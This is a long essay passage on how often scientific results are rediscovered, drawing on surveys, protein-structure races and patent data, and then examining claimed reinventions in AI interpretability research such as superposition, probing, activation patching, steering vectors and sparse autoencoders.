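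Psychology questionnaires offer an unusually good test of whether such embeddings capture meaning, because thousands of people have filled them in. If two scales measure the same trait, people who score high on one should score high on the other. For scales whose statements the model had seen in training, the correlations predicted from the embeddings closely matched the actual ones (r = 0.92). For scales it had not seen, r was 0.63, so the predictions accounted for about 40% of the variation. Such predictions can suggest pairs of scales for a person to check, but they are too weak to show whether two scales measure the same trait.

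Researchers using this method also have to choose a cut-off, because the data don't determine one. Wulff and Mata reasoned that personality has at least five distinct traits. If scales were spread evenly over five traits, four pairs in five would measure different things, so they treated the least similar 80% of pairs as distinct. They call this choice arbitrary but principled. Changing the cut-off changes the number of fallacies, but the balance between jingle and jangle stays about the same. A similar study of AI safety could probably show whether renaming an idea is more common than using one name for different ideas, but its count of renamed ideas would depend largely on the cut-off.

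Similar wording is another source of error. According to *What are we really measuring?*, statements can be grouped together because they share vocabulary, even if they concern different psychological processes. Papers from one laboratory tend to share stock phrases, so they may look more alike than their findings are. *Beyond redundancy* warns that researchers who look only for redundancy easily mistake real differences between concepts for needless duplication. Someone trying to show that AI safety reinvents old ideas could make the same mistake, since two methods that look alike in an abstract may rest on different assumptions about what a model can do.

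### Asking people

The simplest method is to ask researchers, as the sociologist Warren Hagstrom did in 1966 when he surveyed mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists about whether anyone had ever "anticipated" their work. A survey can include projects that researchers dropped after learning of the earlier work, which a program searching papers would miss. Merton thought that scientists' reports of being anticipated were probably truthful, because science rewards originality and they have little reason to disclaim it. But even truthful researchers can report only the cases they know about.

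Experts can instead read the papers and decide. Two historians of ideas, who thought the old lists of multiples were far too generous, proposed tests they could use. Yehuda Elkana would count two discoveries as simultaneous only if they gave related answers to similar problems. Don Patinkin, who examined the claim that others had anticipated Keynes's *General Theory*, asked for a precise definition of the discovery and evidence that the supposed co-discoverers "really meant it". He found that other economists had stated parts of the theory, but seldom as their central message. His test would exclude many supposed precursors in AI safety, such as a remark in the discussion section of a paper about something else.

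Establishing that discoveries were independent takes more work. In a 1984 study of 17 inventions of the same kind of freight-shipping software, Christopher Voss defined what the software had to do, then interviewed people and went through the journals the inventors were reading at the time. This method is reliable but slow, so expert coding suits a sample of candidate pairs better than a whole literature.

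Peer reviews already contain judgements about whether a paper repeats earlier work. Referees often complain that a submission overlooks earlier work, and the ICLR conference publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers. A researcher could collect every complaint that names a specific earlier result and have experts check whether the results match. This would catch repeats that authors didn't know about, before they add the missing citation and the evidence disappears from the published version. But the complaints are an unreliable sign of rediscovery, because some referees want citations to their own papers, and many complaints concern related work that the submission should have discussed but did not repeat. The method also misses work posted only on a forum or a company website, which never gets such a review.

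### Why forgotten precursors escape

The two citation methods work only after other people have built on both papers, which usually doesn't happen while the first version of a rediscovered result remains forgotten.

A large difference in citation counts can by itself keep such a pair off Bikard's list. The number of articles that cite both papers can't exceed the number that cite the less-cited one, so the overlap J can't exceed the smaller citation count divided by the larger. If an old paper has 20 citations and its famous rediscovery has 400, J is at most 5%, far below the required 50%, even if every article that cites the old paper also cites the new one. The pair would also fail the date rule, and quite possibly the minimum of five citations.

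Detection would fail in this way for Mendel's laws. Before 1900, there was no second paper to pair with Mendel's 1866 paper. After that, geneticists cited him along with his rediscoverers, but their papers were published 34 years after his.

Relaxing the rules doesn't help much. More than 13 million of the 17 million pairs in Bikard's first stage had come out more than a year apart, and any forgotten precursors among them were mixed in with a vast amount of background reading. Future vectors do a little better in principle, because they don't require many articles to cite both papers. But the program can learn almost nothing about a paper that almost nobody cites. And if two communities ignore each other, their versions of a result lead to separate bodies of research, so the future vectors end up far apart.

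Citation methods therefore measure nearly the opposite of forgetting, because they find many pairs in a field where people quickly notice and credit parallel work, and none in a field where nobody notices it.

Methods that compare texts can find uncited papers, because a paper's embedding is computed from its text. However, they return a great many candidates and can't distinguish a rediscovery from a follow-up, a textbook summary or a deliberate replication, so somebody has to read the papers.

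### Why forum posts are hard to include

Much of AI safety's early discussion took place on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which citation databases are not designed to cover. Bikard had to discard 142,509 of the 744,583 distinct references in his sample, or 19%, mostly because he could not find them in the databases he used to identify authors. Some were not journal articles. The same filter applied to AI safety would remove every forum post, including those that first stated an idea.

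Posts also usually cite earlier work by linking a few words instead of listing references in parentheses, so a program can't find these citations by looking for brackets. An author may revise a post years later without changing its date. Sometimes the relevant idea appears in a comment on someone else's post. Researchers also often publish one result as a preprint, a company blog post and a forum summary, and a program that fails to match the authors' names and pseudonyms will count these as three discoveries.

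Leaving out forum posts also distorts the vocabulary method. If a term circulates on a forum for three years and two conference papers then use it in the same year, the program records a simultaneous innovation, even though both authors may have picked up the term from the same post.

Text embeddings are the method best suited to forum posts, because the posts are public, dated and available in full. But posts are informal and often long, and they argue by analogy where a conference paper would report an experiment, so a model may place two posts on different subjects closer together than a post and a paper with the same idea. Wulff and Mata's drop from 0.92 to 0.63 came from moving to new statements of the same kind, and moving between kinds of writing could well cause a larger drop.

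### One pair through three methods

The October 2025 papers on inoculation prompting make a convenient test, because it is already clear that the two groups worked independently.

Bikard's published list can't contain the pair, since PubMed covers biomedicine. If someone reran his search on a database that includes arXiv, the papers by Tan's group and by Wichers and colleagues would pass the first conditions, because they came out in the same month and share no author. Their full text would also be available, because arXiv is free. The result would then depend on how later authors cite them. If 50 articles cite Tan, 45 cite Wichers and 30 cite both, J is 30/65, or 46%, and the pair fails. It would pass if five of the articles that cite only one paper cited both instead. The two groups improved their chances by agreeing on a name and announcing the papers together, which gives later authors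 a reason to cite both. But a single article that cited both papers only in separate sentences would still remove the pair, because Bikard's 2013 rule requires every article that cites both to cite them side by side.

Kim and colleagues' network should detect the pair once enough articles have cited the two papers. People who build on one version of the method mostly build on the other too, so the two future vectors should nearly coincide. Wichers and colleagues cite Tan, which would distort the disruption index but makes little difference to this comparison. The program could not show that the groups worked separately, so a person would have to establish that from the joint forum post.

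The shared name makes this pair easy for a text method to detect, since any search for "inoculation prompting" finds both papers. A fairer test would remove the name and compare the descriptions of the method. These should be similar, since both papers add a line to the training prompts and remove it later. The experiments would make the embeddings less similar, because the two groups mostly tested the method on different tasks. In Wulff and Mata's terms, the pair has similar content and identical labels, so it involves no renaming. It would have been a clear example of a jangle if the groups had never made contact and had chosen different names.

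Rediscovery is harder to detect if the earlier paper on emergent misalignment replaces Wichers and colleagues in the comparison with Tan. Under a broad definition of the idea, its experiment with an educational prompt makes it a precursor of both October papers. But most people cite it for its main finding, so its future vector will point towards research on emergent misalignment in general. If 600 articles cite it and 50 cite Tan, J can't exceed about 8%. The earlier paper's abstract is also mostly about something else, so an embedding of the abstract would probably miss the connection.

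To catch precursors of this kind, a program has to compare individual findings. At five findings per paper, the 999 conference papers on safety from 2026 would yield about 5,000 findings, and so about 12.5 million pairs to compare. If only the most similar 0.1% went to experts, they would still have about 12,500 pairs to read, which would take about 1,000 hours at five minutes each. A language model could do most of that reading cheaply, if experts checked a sample of its verdicts.

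## How common is it in fields where it has been measured?

Comparing thousands of findings by meaning takes a lot of work, and the best estimates from other fields come from cases where researchers could avoid doing it themselves. A sociologist asked scientists directly. Two economists used a database that groups molecules by their chemical sequence, and patent examiners already compare inventions as part of their job. The rates vary from 0.02% to 63%, mostly because the studies counted different things.

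### What scientists reported in 1966

*Competition in Science* (Hagstrom, 1974) reported that more than 60% of the scientists and mathematicians surveyed had been "anticipated" at least once, meaning that another scientist had published their discovery first. Clancy gives the exact figures as 63% at least once and 16% more than once. Hagstrom randomly sampled scientists and mathematicians at US universities that offered graduate degrees in their fields. *For Money or Glory?* (Hong and Walsh, 2008) reports that 1,947 people responded, a rate of 89%.

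These figures cover whole careers, so they can be high even if the risk on any one project is low. A question about current research is a better guide to that risk. When asked how worried they were that somebody would anticipate their current research, 1.2% of respondents answered that somebody already had. Clancy assumes that respondents were on average halfway through their projects and that the risk stays constant throughout a project, which doubles the figure to about 2.5% per project. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because anyone who had already dropped a project after being anticipated would have answered about their next one.

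At 2.5% per project, a scientist needs about 39 projects to reach a 63% chance of having lost at least one. That is a lot, but possible for people who publish several papers a year. It is odder that only 16% reported more than one loss. If losses fell at random on similar scientists, and 63% had lost at least once, about 26% should have lost more than once. Hagstrom found that competition leads scientists to change specialties, which would spare some of them a second loss. Scientists may also remember one bad case and forget the rest.

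Respondents decided for themselves what counted as the same discovery. Either a rival who published a month earlier or a forgotten author from 1930 could have anticipated them, so the 63% may mix simultaneous discovery with rediscovery in unknown proportions.

Hong and Walsh compared Hagstrom's answers with a much smaller survey from 1998. Across mathematics, physics and experimental biology, the share of scientists who were at least slightly worried about being anticipated rose from 64% to 74%. Most of the rise came from experimental biology, where the share went from 63% to 81%, while physics hardly changed. Hong and Walsh merged "already anticipated" with "very concerned", so their comparison doesn't show whether the 1.2% also rose.

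### A near-census of protein structures

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of large molecules, mostly proteins. Journals require them to deposit each finished structure in a shared database, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The database keeps the structure hidden until the paper comes out, usually two to six months later, and releases it after a year if no paper appears. The database is therefore a nearly complete record of finished projects, including some that never reached a journal.

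Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used these dates to find races. A project lost a race if another team's structure of the same or a very similar protein became public after the project had deposited its own structure but before that structure was released. The losing team had therefore finished without seeing the winner's structure. Proteins counted as the same or very similar if their sequences fell into a group with at least 50% similarity, so nobody had to judge whether two papers meant the same thing.

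In one race, a team at Leiden University collected its data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine did. But Irvine deposited its structure first, on 27 March 2013, a week before Leiden. Irvine's structure became public in June and Leiden's in August. The Leiden team learned of the rival paper while its own was under review, and wrote that the two groups had found essentially the same arrangement of the molecules.

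Between 1999 and 2017 there were 1,611 such races, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or just under 5%. Hill and Stein put the chance of being scooped at 2.9%, which is lower because it excludes the winner of each race. Clancy uses the 2.9% as the rate of independent discovery, but 5% is the better figure for the share of projects involved in a multiple discovery, since both the winner and the loser made the discovery.

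Even the 5% figure leaves out a good deal, because Hill and Stein dropped near ties, including pairs that a journal published as companion papers. Such ties may be common, at least in leading journals. Bikard and Marx found in *Hubs as lampposts* that 46% of the simultaneous discoveries they studied had appeared back to back in the same issue.

The main count also excludes teams that lost earlier, after collecting their data but before depositing a structure. Hill and Stein had usable data on 1,778 of these early losers and 979 late ones. If that ratio held across the whole database, about 8% of projects lost to a rival sometime after data collection. Teams that gave up before depositing anything would add to that figure.

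Many of the early losers' papers looked like follow-up studies rather than repeats by the time they came out. These teams took 1.4 years longer than the late losers to get from data to release. They put more structures into each paper, and their titles more often contained words such as "function" or "mechanism".

A third of the late losers cited the winning paper, and the share rose to 64% when the two releases were more than eight months apart. Citations between parallel papers are therefore common here too. Such citations may have lowered Huang's count for machine learning.

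Hill and Stein also asked structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project and to estimate the chance of being scooped before publication. The 822 respondents gave an average estimate of 27%. The actual rate was 2.9% overall and 8.1% among projects similar to the one in the question. Hill and Stein point out that respondents may have had looser kinds of overlap in mind. Still, people who knew their field well overestimated the risk at least threefold, so a widespread feeling in AI safety that somebody else is always doing the same project is weak evidence about how often it happens.

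Structural biology differs from AI safety in ways that affect the rate. The question of a protein's structure has one right answer, so two competent teams working on it will almost certainly reach the same result. Hill and Stein contrast this with economics, where two papers on the minimum wage may use such different methods and settings that the first doesn't scoop the second. Much of AI safety is probably more like economics in this respect. Structural biologists also give rivals little warning, since 80% of those in the survey said they rarely or never circulate findings before journal publication.

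### Patents

Until March 2013, the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if a rival had filed first. If an examiner found that two parties had claimed the same invention at about the same time, the patent office could open a case called an *interference*. Three judges then studied laboratory notebooks and testimony to decide who was first to have the idea and put it into working form. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020), in *The Paper Trail of Knowledge Spillovers*, assembled the cases that ended between 1998 and 2014.

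Clancy counts 1,329 decisions in their data. Since a decision took a few years, he compares them with about 6.3 million applications from 1996 to 2012, which gives a rate of 0.02%. Each case had at least two parties, so about twice that share of applications was involved.

This is far below the rates for scientific papers, partly because the test was strict. The claims had to be identical or nearly so, both parties had to file at about the same time, and an examiner had to notice. Interference counts also leave out anyone who saw a rival's patent and never filed. As Thompson and Kuhn note in their work on patent races, there is then no losing patent to look for.

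Clancy's other patent estimate concerns repeats that came years later. He takes its ingredients from two earlier studies:

1. Of 1.4 million US patents issued between 1999 and 2007, examiners cited about 14% as grounds for rejecting a later application, filed between 2008 and 2017, because it wasn't new.
2. Many such rejections are minor, since applicants often claim too much at first and then narrow the claim. In a separate sample of applications, examiners rejected 56% for lack of novelty at some stage, but only 32% of all applications failed.
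3. Even if every failure was due to lack of novelty, only 32/56, or 57%, of those rejections were fatal.
4. Multiplying 14% by 57% gives 8% of patents reinvented over a decade, or roughly 0.8% a year.

Clancy presents the 8% as a rough upper bound and doesn't put much weight on it. It could be too high because some applicants knew of the earlier patent and were trying to get a slightly altered copy past the examiner, or too low because other inventors found the patent in a search and stopped. The figure also depends on when inventors can read each other's patents, since Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2018) found in *Patent Publication and Technology Spillovers* that publication reduces overlap.

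The 8% isn't a firm ceiling, because the multiplication doesn't account for one patent blocking several applications. If each cited patent had blocked two, with independent outcomes, 82% of the cited patents would have stopped at least one application for good, and the estimate would rise to about 11%.

### Communities that lose contact

Two historical separations suggest that a field cut off from its neighbours may diverge from them rather than repeat their work more often.

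Clancy describes a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger of scientists on the two sides of the First World War. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, joint conferences largely stopped, and the share of citations that went to the other side's papers fell by 85%. To see whether the two sides were still working on the same things, the researchers translated paper titles into English and compared each title with the most similar ones from each side. Before the war, an American paper was about as similar to its closest matches from Germany and its allies as to those from the United States. During the war, the similarity to enemy papers fell year after year. Afterwards it stopped falling but didn't fully recover.

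Titles show a paper's topic but not its findings, so this is only indirect evidence about repeated results. The war probably also changed what governments wanted from scientists and what they let scientists publish, which may explain some of the drift.

Soviet and American mathematicians were separated for much longer. Clancy draws on a study by Borjas and Doran, who describe how Andrei Kolmogorov built up a school at Moscow State University from the 1930s on. One of his students, Vladimir Arnold, solved a famous problem posed by David Hilbert and started the field of symplectic topology. American mathematicians did much less in these areas than the size of their community would suggest. After the Soviet Union opened up, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years, and learned that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively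 on such problems.

American mathematicians began citing Soviet papers much more, but Clancy notes that their overall output and the citations it received didn't change much. Perhaps the most important ideas had already reached the West, or mathematicians on both sides had found them independently. He suggests testing this by taking the 100 most cited Soviet papers that never reached the West and counting how many had an American counterpart.

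In the formula r = p × m, isolation raises m, the share of precedents that authors miss. These cases suggest that it can also lower p, the share of results that have a precedent. Suppose two communities in close contact work on the same problems, 40% of one community's results have a precedent in the other, and its authors miss 10% of those precedents. The rediscovery rate is 4%. Now suppose the communities lose contact, so that authors miss every precedent, and their interests diverge until only 3% of results have one. The rate falls to 3%.

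Ganguli and colleagues studied patent interferences, which are disputes over who first invented something, and found that the rival inventors were 1.4 to 4.0 times as likely to live in the same area as comparable pairs of inventors. They attribute this to shared local knowledge, because people who draw on the same ideas tend to invent the same things. If that also holds in research, a close-knit group that reads little outside work may repeat its own members' results more often than outsiders' results.

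### Which results get found more than once

The low rates seem to conflict with the long lists of famous multiples. The writer Brian Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily (2025), reviewed the history of invention and concluded that multiple invention was "extremely common". Clancy reconciles the two by arguing that people discover important, foreseeable results many times and most other results only once.

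He starts by asking what would have happened if the person who found a result had dropped the project. Suppose somebody else has the same chance q of publishing it in each following year. The probability that nobody has done so after 20 years is then

(1 − q)^20

The probability that a result stays unfound for two decades is 67% if q is 2% and 54% if q is 3%, so a typical result is more likely than not to stay unfound that long. If a project takes two years, so that the risk of 2 to 3% is spread over both, the probability rises to 74–82%. But if q is 10%, as it might be for an important problem, the probability falls to 12%.

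Clancy admits that q may not stay constant. It could rise as researchers fill in the surrounding knowledge, or fall as they move on to other topics.

Differences between results matter more than he suggests, because very different sets of results can have the same average q. Suppose one result in ten is important and has a q of 21%, while the other nine have a q of 1%. The average is 3%, as before. After 20 years, researchers have found 99% of the important results but only 18% of the rest. That leaves 74% of all results unfound, compared with 54% if every result had a q of 3%.

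The evidence that important results attract more people is fairly strong. In Hill and Stein's data, projects in a race received about 26 citations in five years, compared with about 17 for other projects. The race itself might have drawn attention to the protein, so this comparison alone can't show which came first. But according to Clancy, Hill and Stein also predicted each protein's citations from what scientists could have known before they started, such as whether it occurs in humans, and found that more teams worked on proteins with higher predicted citations. The most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Hagstrom found that highly cited scientists were more likely to report having been anticipated, even after he allowed for how much they published. When patent examiners reject applications, they cite valuable earlier patents more often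 than less valuable ones.

This fits poorly with Merton's hypothesis that all discoveries are in principle multiples. The Poisson model that fits his historical list implies that 42% of found results are multiples, while a share of 2.5% corresponds to an average of only 0.05 discoverers per possible result. Merton could reply that many researchers would have made the same discovery but stopped when they heard of the first one. In structural biology, however, the hidden deposits include many projects that were scooped at a late stage and would otherwise go uncounted, and the rate is still only about 5%.

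According to Clancy, the results that depend most on individual researchers are those whose importance nobody could see beforehand. Few people look for them, so if one researcher gives up, another may not succeed for a long time.

### The rates together

The table also includes the figure for new words from Painter and colleagues.

| Source | Population and period | What counts as a repeat | Rate |
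|---|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom | US academic scientists, careers up to 1966 | Another scientist published first, at least once | 63% of scientists |
| Clancy, from Hagstrom's survey | The same scientists, current project | Another scientist has already published | 1.2% of scientists; perhaps 2.5% of projects |
| Hill and Stein | Structural biology projects, 1999–2017 | Two teams finish the same or a very similar structure before either is public | Just under 5% of projects in a race; 2.9% scooped |
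| Painter and colleagues | Evolutionary medicine papers, 2007–2011 | Two or more papers introduce the same lasting new word in one year | 5.6% of new words |
| Clancy, from interferences | US patent applications, 1996–2012 | The patent office decides an interference case | 0.02% of applications |
| Clancy, from novelty rejections | US patents issued 1999–2007, later applications filed 2008–2017 | The patent blocks a later application, which fails | Roughly 8% of patents per decade |

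These rates can't be compared directly, because they are shares of different things over different periods, and each study used its own test for whether two pieces of work were the same. Hagstrom's 63% and 1.2% came from the same people answering the same questionnaire, but they differ about fiftyfold because one covers a career and the other a single unfinished project. The two patent figures come from the same patent office but differ four-hundredfold. Dividing the 8% by ten to get a yearly rate still leaves a fortyfold gap, because an interference required a formal case and nearly simultaneous claims to the same invention, while a novelty rejection required only an earlier document.

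Most of the rates also concern simultaneous discovery. Only the 8% rate specifically measures work that repeated something already public, which is the usual complaint about AI safety research. That rate is the least certain in the table.

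## Which results has AI safety research found again?

AI safety has only individual cases to compare with those rates. Most come from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Critics who wanted AI safety researchers to read more widely chose many of the cases.

Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, made the most detailed charges in 2023, in a series of posts called the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence. He later qualified several of them in an interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the history of two communities. NLP interpretability developed among academics who study how computers process human language, and it held its first dedicated workshop in 2018. Mechanistic interpretability began in 2020 with image classifiers and turned to language models in 2021. According to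 Saphra and Wiegreffe, the newcomers did not engage with researchers already doing similar work and often reinvented those researchers' methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe had both published in the older community, so they knew the earlier work well but also had a stake in who gets the credit.

Reading the papers and their reference lists is the best way to check how similar two results are and whether the later authors knew about the earlier one. Many claims of rediscovery look weaker after a close reading.

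### Superposition and entanglement

Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars. Mechanistic interpretability researchers call these neurons *polysemantic* and usually explain them by *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. Casper complained that machine learning researchers had been studying much the same problem since at least 2012 under the name *entanglement*.

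The observation behind the hypothesis is also older than the new terms. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* traces it to a 2013 finding by Szegedy and colleagues that single neurons in image models were no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. Arora and colleagues had already used the word "superposition" in 2016 for the way a word's embedding combines its different meanings.

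But entanglement and superposition are not quite the same thing. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, each as a direction at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Both neurons respond to both features, so the layer is entangled and its neurons are polysemantic. There is no superposition, because the two directions are at right angles and a rotation would give each feature its own neuron. If the same two neurons represent three features, spaced 120 degrees apart, the features are in superposition, and no rotation can give each one its own neuron. Whenever one feature is fully active, it also registers as −0.5 on each of the other two, since the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5. The network can keep the features apart only if few of them are active at once.

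Entanglement therefore describes mixed neurons, and superposition is one hypothesis about what causes them. The difference matters because superposition may not be the only cause. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, cites a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough neurons for every feature.

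The researchers who popularised the new terms knew the older work, which they renamed while adding a narrower claim. Anthropic's team wrote in 2022 that feature superposition wasn't a new idea, and pointed to neuroscience and to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a signal from few measurements. Olah (2023) discussed the link to a classic idea in neuroscience again in *Distributed Representations* because people kept asking about it. Casper agreed with Filan that the citations exist, but thought the discussion could have been better.

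Casper still thought the separate vocabulary caused problems. His example was the *softmax linear unit*, which Anthropic published in 2022 as a way to make neurons easier to interpret. It makes strongly active neurons suppress the others in their layer. Neuroscientists call this lateral inhibition, and Casper said that researchers who study entanglement had long known it could help. Filan replied that the Anthropic paper mentions lateral inhibition by name, so Anthropic's researchers did not have to reinvent it. Casper agreed that they probably knew about it. He worried more that readers who follow only the safety labs might overrate this technique and never hear of the alternatives.

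That worry is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it. When Filan asked which outside research the community was neglecting, Casper recommended work that automatically generates inputs to expose a network's faults, but admitted that this wasn't his best answer. He also offered a counterargument, that Turing machines and the lambda calculus turned out to be equivalent definitions of computation, and computer scientists arguably learned more from having both.

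### Probing for truth

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations (the numbers its neurons produce) to find out what information they contain. For example, if a probe can predict from the activations whether a sentence is in the past tense, the activations contain information about tense. NLP researchers began using probes in a series of papers from about 2015. By 2023, newcomers had taken up probes often enough for the NLP researcher Jacob Andreas to joke that "it's that time of the year when we reinvent probing again" (quoted by Saphra and Wiegreffe).

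Casper's main example was contrast-consistent search, a method for finding out what a language model takes to be true, even if its answers are false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, describe it in four steps:

1. Take a yes-no question and write two versions, one answered "Yes" and the other "No".
2. Record the model's activations for each version. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" versions from the one and the average of all the "No" versions from the other, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
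3. Train a probe that turns the activations into two probabilities, p⁺ that the "Yes" version is true and p⁻ that the "No" version is.
4. Adjust the probe to make this quantity as small as possible, averaged over all questions:

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first part of the score is large if the two probabilities don't add up to 1. The second is large if neither probability is close to 0. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 scores 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The probe is trained without labels showing which answers are correct. It was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for an ordinary probe trained on the correct answers.

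Casper thought "contrastive probing" would have been a better name for the method, and complained that Burns and colleagues had not engaged with the literature on probes. He was right about the literature. Their related work section covers prompting and truthfulness, and they cite neither Alain and Bengio's early paper on linear probes nor Belinkov's 2022 review. But they call their classifier a probe throughout, so they knew the technique. Casper pointed to a 2021 paper by Hoyt and colleagues as an earlier case of probing without labels. However, the method of Burns and colleagues is new in using the logic of truth and negation in place of labels, so the two papers do not report the same result.

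The method has a weakness that more familiarity with the older literature might have exposed sooner. Any property that belongs to exactly one version in each pair would let the probe answer 1 for one version and 0 for the other every time, and so get a perfect score of zero, whether or not the property has anything to do with truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) addresses this problem and notes that the most prominent feature left after step 2 need not be knowledge. NLP researchers had already run into a similar problem when some early probes appeared to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. But that work mostly concerned probes trained on labels, and this weakness lies in the part of the method that was new, so a better literature review would not have supplied the answer.

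The gap in the citations also closed quickly. The 2024 paper, which came about nineteen months after Burns and colleagues' paper, classes the method as unsupervised probing and cites Alain and Bengio.

### Patching and steering

*Activation patching* tests which parts of a network are responsible for an answer. A researcher runs the model on "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", then on the same text with Vanessa in place of Bob. They copy some activations from the Vanessa run into the Bob run. If the model now answers "Vanessa", the copied activations carried the name.

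Saphra and Wiegreffe found that a popular 2022 guide to mechanistic interpretability, by Neel Nanda, credited this technique to a paper that Kevin Meng and colleagues had published the same year. In fact Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues had each applied it to neural networks in 2020. This looks like rediscovery from a distance, but Meng's group had cited Vig's paper. What went wrong was the credit, and a newcomer who relied on the guide would have missed two years of work. (The two papers from 2020 may themselves be a simultaneous discovery, inside the older community.)

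*Steering vectors* have a longer history. In 2013 researchers found that they could do arithmetic with word embeddings. For example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". Subramani and colleagues (2022) searched for a vector that would make a language model produce a chosen sentence when added to its activations. A year later Alexander Turner and colleagues, from the AI safety community, got a steering vector without any search, by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for an opposite prompt, such as "Hate" from "Love". Turner's group discussed Subramani's paper and presented their own method as a simpler recipe, which makes it a normal improvement on a known method.

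Some complaints from the older community are harder to dismiss. Yonatan Belinkov, who wrote the 2022 review of probing, objected in 2023 to a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues on reading and controlling a model's internal representations. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, he found that it omitted about five years of work, including direct precedents and better baselines. If a paper compares its method with weak baselines, readers can't tell how much of the improvement is real, which is a problem whether or not its results are rediscoveries.

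### Sparse autoencoders

If networks do store features in superposition, researchers need a way to separate them again. The tool they settled on, the *sparse autoencoder*, has the best-documented ancestry of any in the field. It rewrites each set of activations x as a sum of a few features taken from a large learned dictionary:

x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …

Each f is the direction of a feature and each c measures how active that feature is. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

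‖x − x̂‖² + α(|c₁| + |c₂| + …)

The first term keeps the reconstruction x̂ close to the original, and the second pushes most of the c's to zero. A larger α gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

Bruno Olshausen and David Field used this idea in 1996 to break photographs of natural scenes into simple patterns, and the patterns resembled those that cells in the brain's visual cortex respond to. *Position* (2025) traces the neural-network version to papers by Coates and Ng in 2011 and Makhzani and Frey in 2014, which also dealt with images.

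Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied sparse coding to language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They acknowledge its origins, calling their task equivalent to a "well-known problem" and citing Olshausen and Field. They also cite a 2021 paper by Yun and colleagues as similar to their own, since it had already used sparse dictionaries on the layers of a language model. Olshausen, one of the originators of sparse coding, co-wrote that paper.

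Cunningham and colleagues also leave out most of the NLP papers on sparse encodings, from 2018 onwards, that Saphra and Wiegreffe list. In one of the omitted papers, Subramanian and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on word embeddings to make them interpretable. A commenter on *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions*, the forum post in which Cunningham and colleagues announced their work, remarked that most of the citations in the introduction went to other safety teams. One author replied that they had searched mainly for work on sparse coding and ways to decompose activations, that this was "maybe not enough", and that they had found little beyond Yun's work.

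This is the closest thing to a true rediscovery on record in interpretability. The 2018 paper used the same kind of tool for the same purpose, and the later authors seem not to have known of it. The results still differ, because that type of word embedding gives each word one fixed list of numbers, whereas a language model's activations change with context. Knowing about the 2018 paper might have saved some trial and error in training, but it would not have shown whether the tool worked on a modern language model.

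Cunningham and colleagues posted their paper in September 2023. On 4 October, a team at Anthropic published the same approach in Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), *Towards Monosemanticity*. A member of the first team then wrote *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, which opens with the many similarities. The papers appeared within a few weeks of each other, too close together for either team to have taken the idea from the other's paper, so this was a simultaneous discovery. It was not fully independent, because both teams were following up the same published suggestion. Anthropic had publicly suggested dictionary learning as a remedy for superposition in 2022, and Cunningham and colleagues built on an interim report that Sharkey and colleagues had posted on the Alignment Forum.

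The duplication was useful because the teams studied different parts of different models, so readers could check each paper against the other. Cunningham's group worked mainly on the *residual stream*, the running total that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to, in models of 70 million and 410 million parameters. Its results on the layers of neurons were mixed, and many of the features learned there never became active. Bricken's group decomposed a layer of 512 neurons in a model with a single transformer layer. Many follow-up papers appeared over the next year, and by mid-2024 researchers were extracting features from models with billions of parameters.

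### Similar problems without a shared result

Some of Casper's charges of reinvention point to a shared problem rather than a repeated result. He argued that explaining a network as a set of circuits amounts to writing a program that does what the network does. That is the aim of program synthesis, an established field whose methods have had trouble with large problems. A reader replied that this may be a good reason to study program synthesis, but that "reinventing" was far too strong a word. The reply seems right, since Casper named no finding about circuits that had appeared first in program synthesis. Barez and colleagues suggest a closer precedent. In the 1990s, Giles, Omlin and others extracted finite-state machines, which move between a fixed list of states according to simple rules, from small recurrent networks. They were also recovering the procedure a network had learned, about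 thirty years before anyone looked for circuits in large language models.

*Causal scrubbing*, which Redwood Research published in 2022, tests whether an explanation of a network is correct. Researchers replace the activations that the explanation treats as irrelevant with activations from other inputs, then check whether the network still performs. Casper called the approach exciting, but he objected to one way of finding explanations to test, removing parts of the network until only those needed for the task remain, which he said is just network compression. He cited 2020 work by Ramanujan and colleagues, who got networks with random weights to perform tasks purely by deleting connections. A reduced network that can do a task therefore doesn't prove that the full network does it the same way. This is a good warning about evidence, but it doesn't identify a repeated result.

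A commenter on Casper's charges named a more serious precedent, *causal abstraction*, which Geiger, Icard and Potts had been developing since 2020. Their method also swaps activations between inputs and checks whether the network responds as a simpler model of it predicts. The two methods are similar but have differences worth examining, and Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev wrote a formal comparison of them in 2023.

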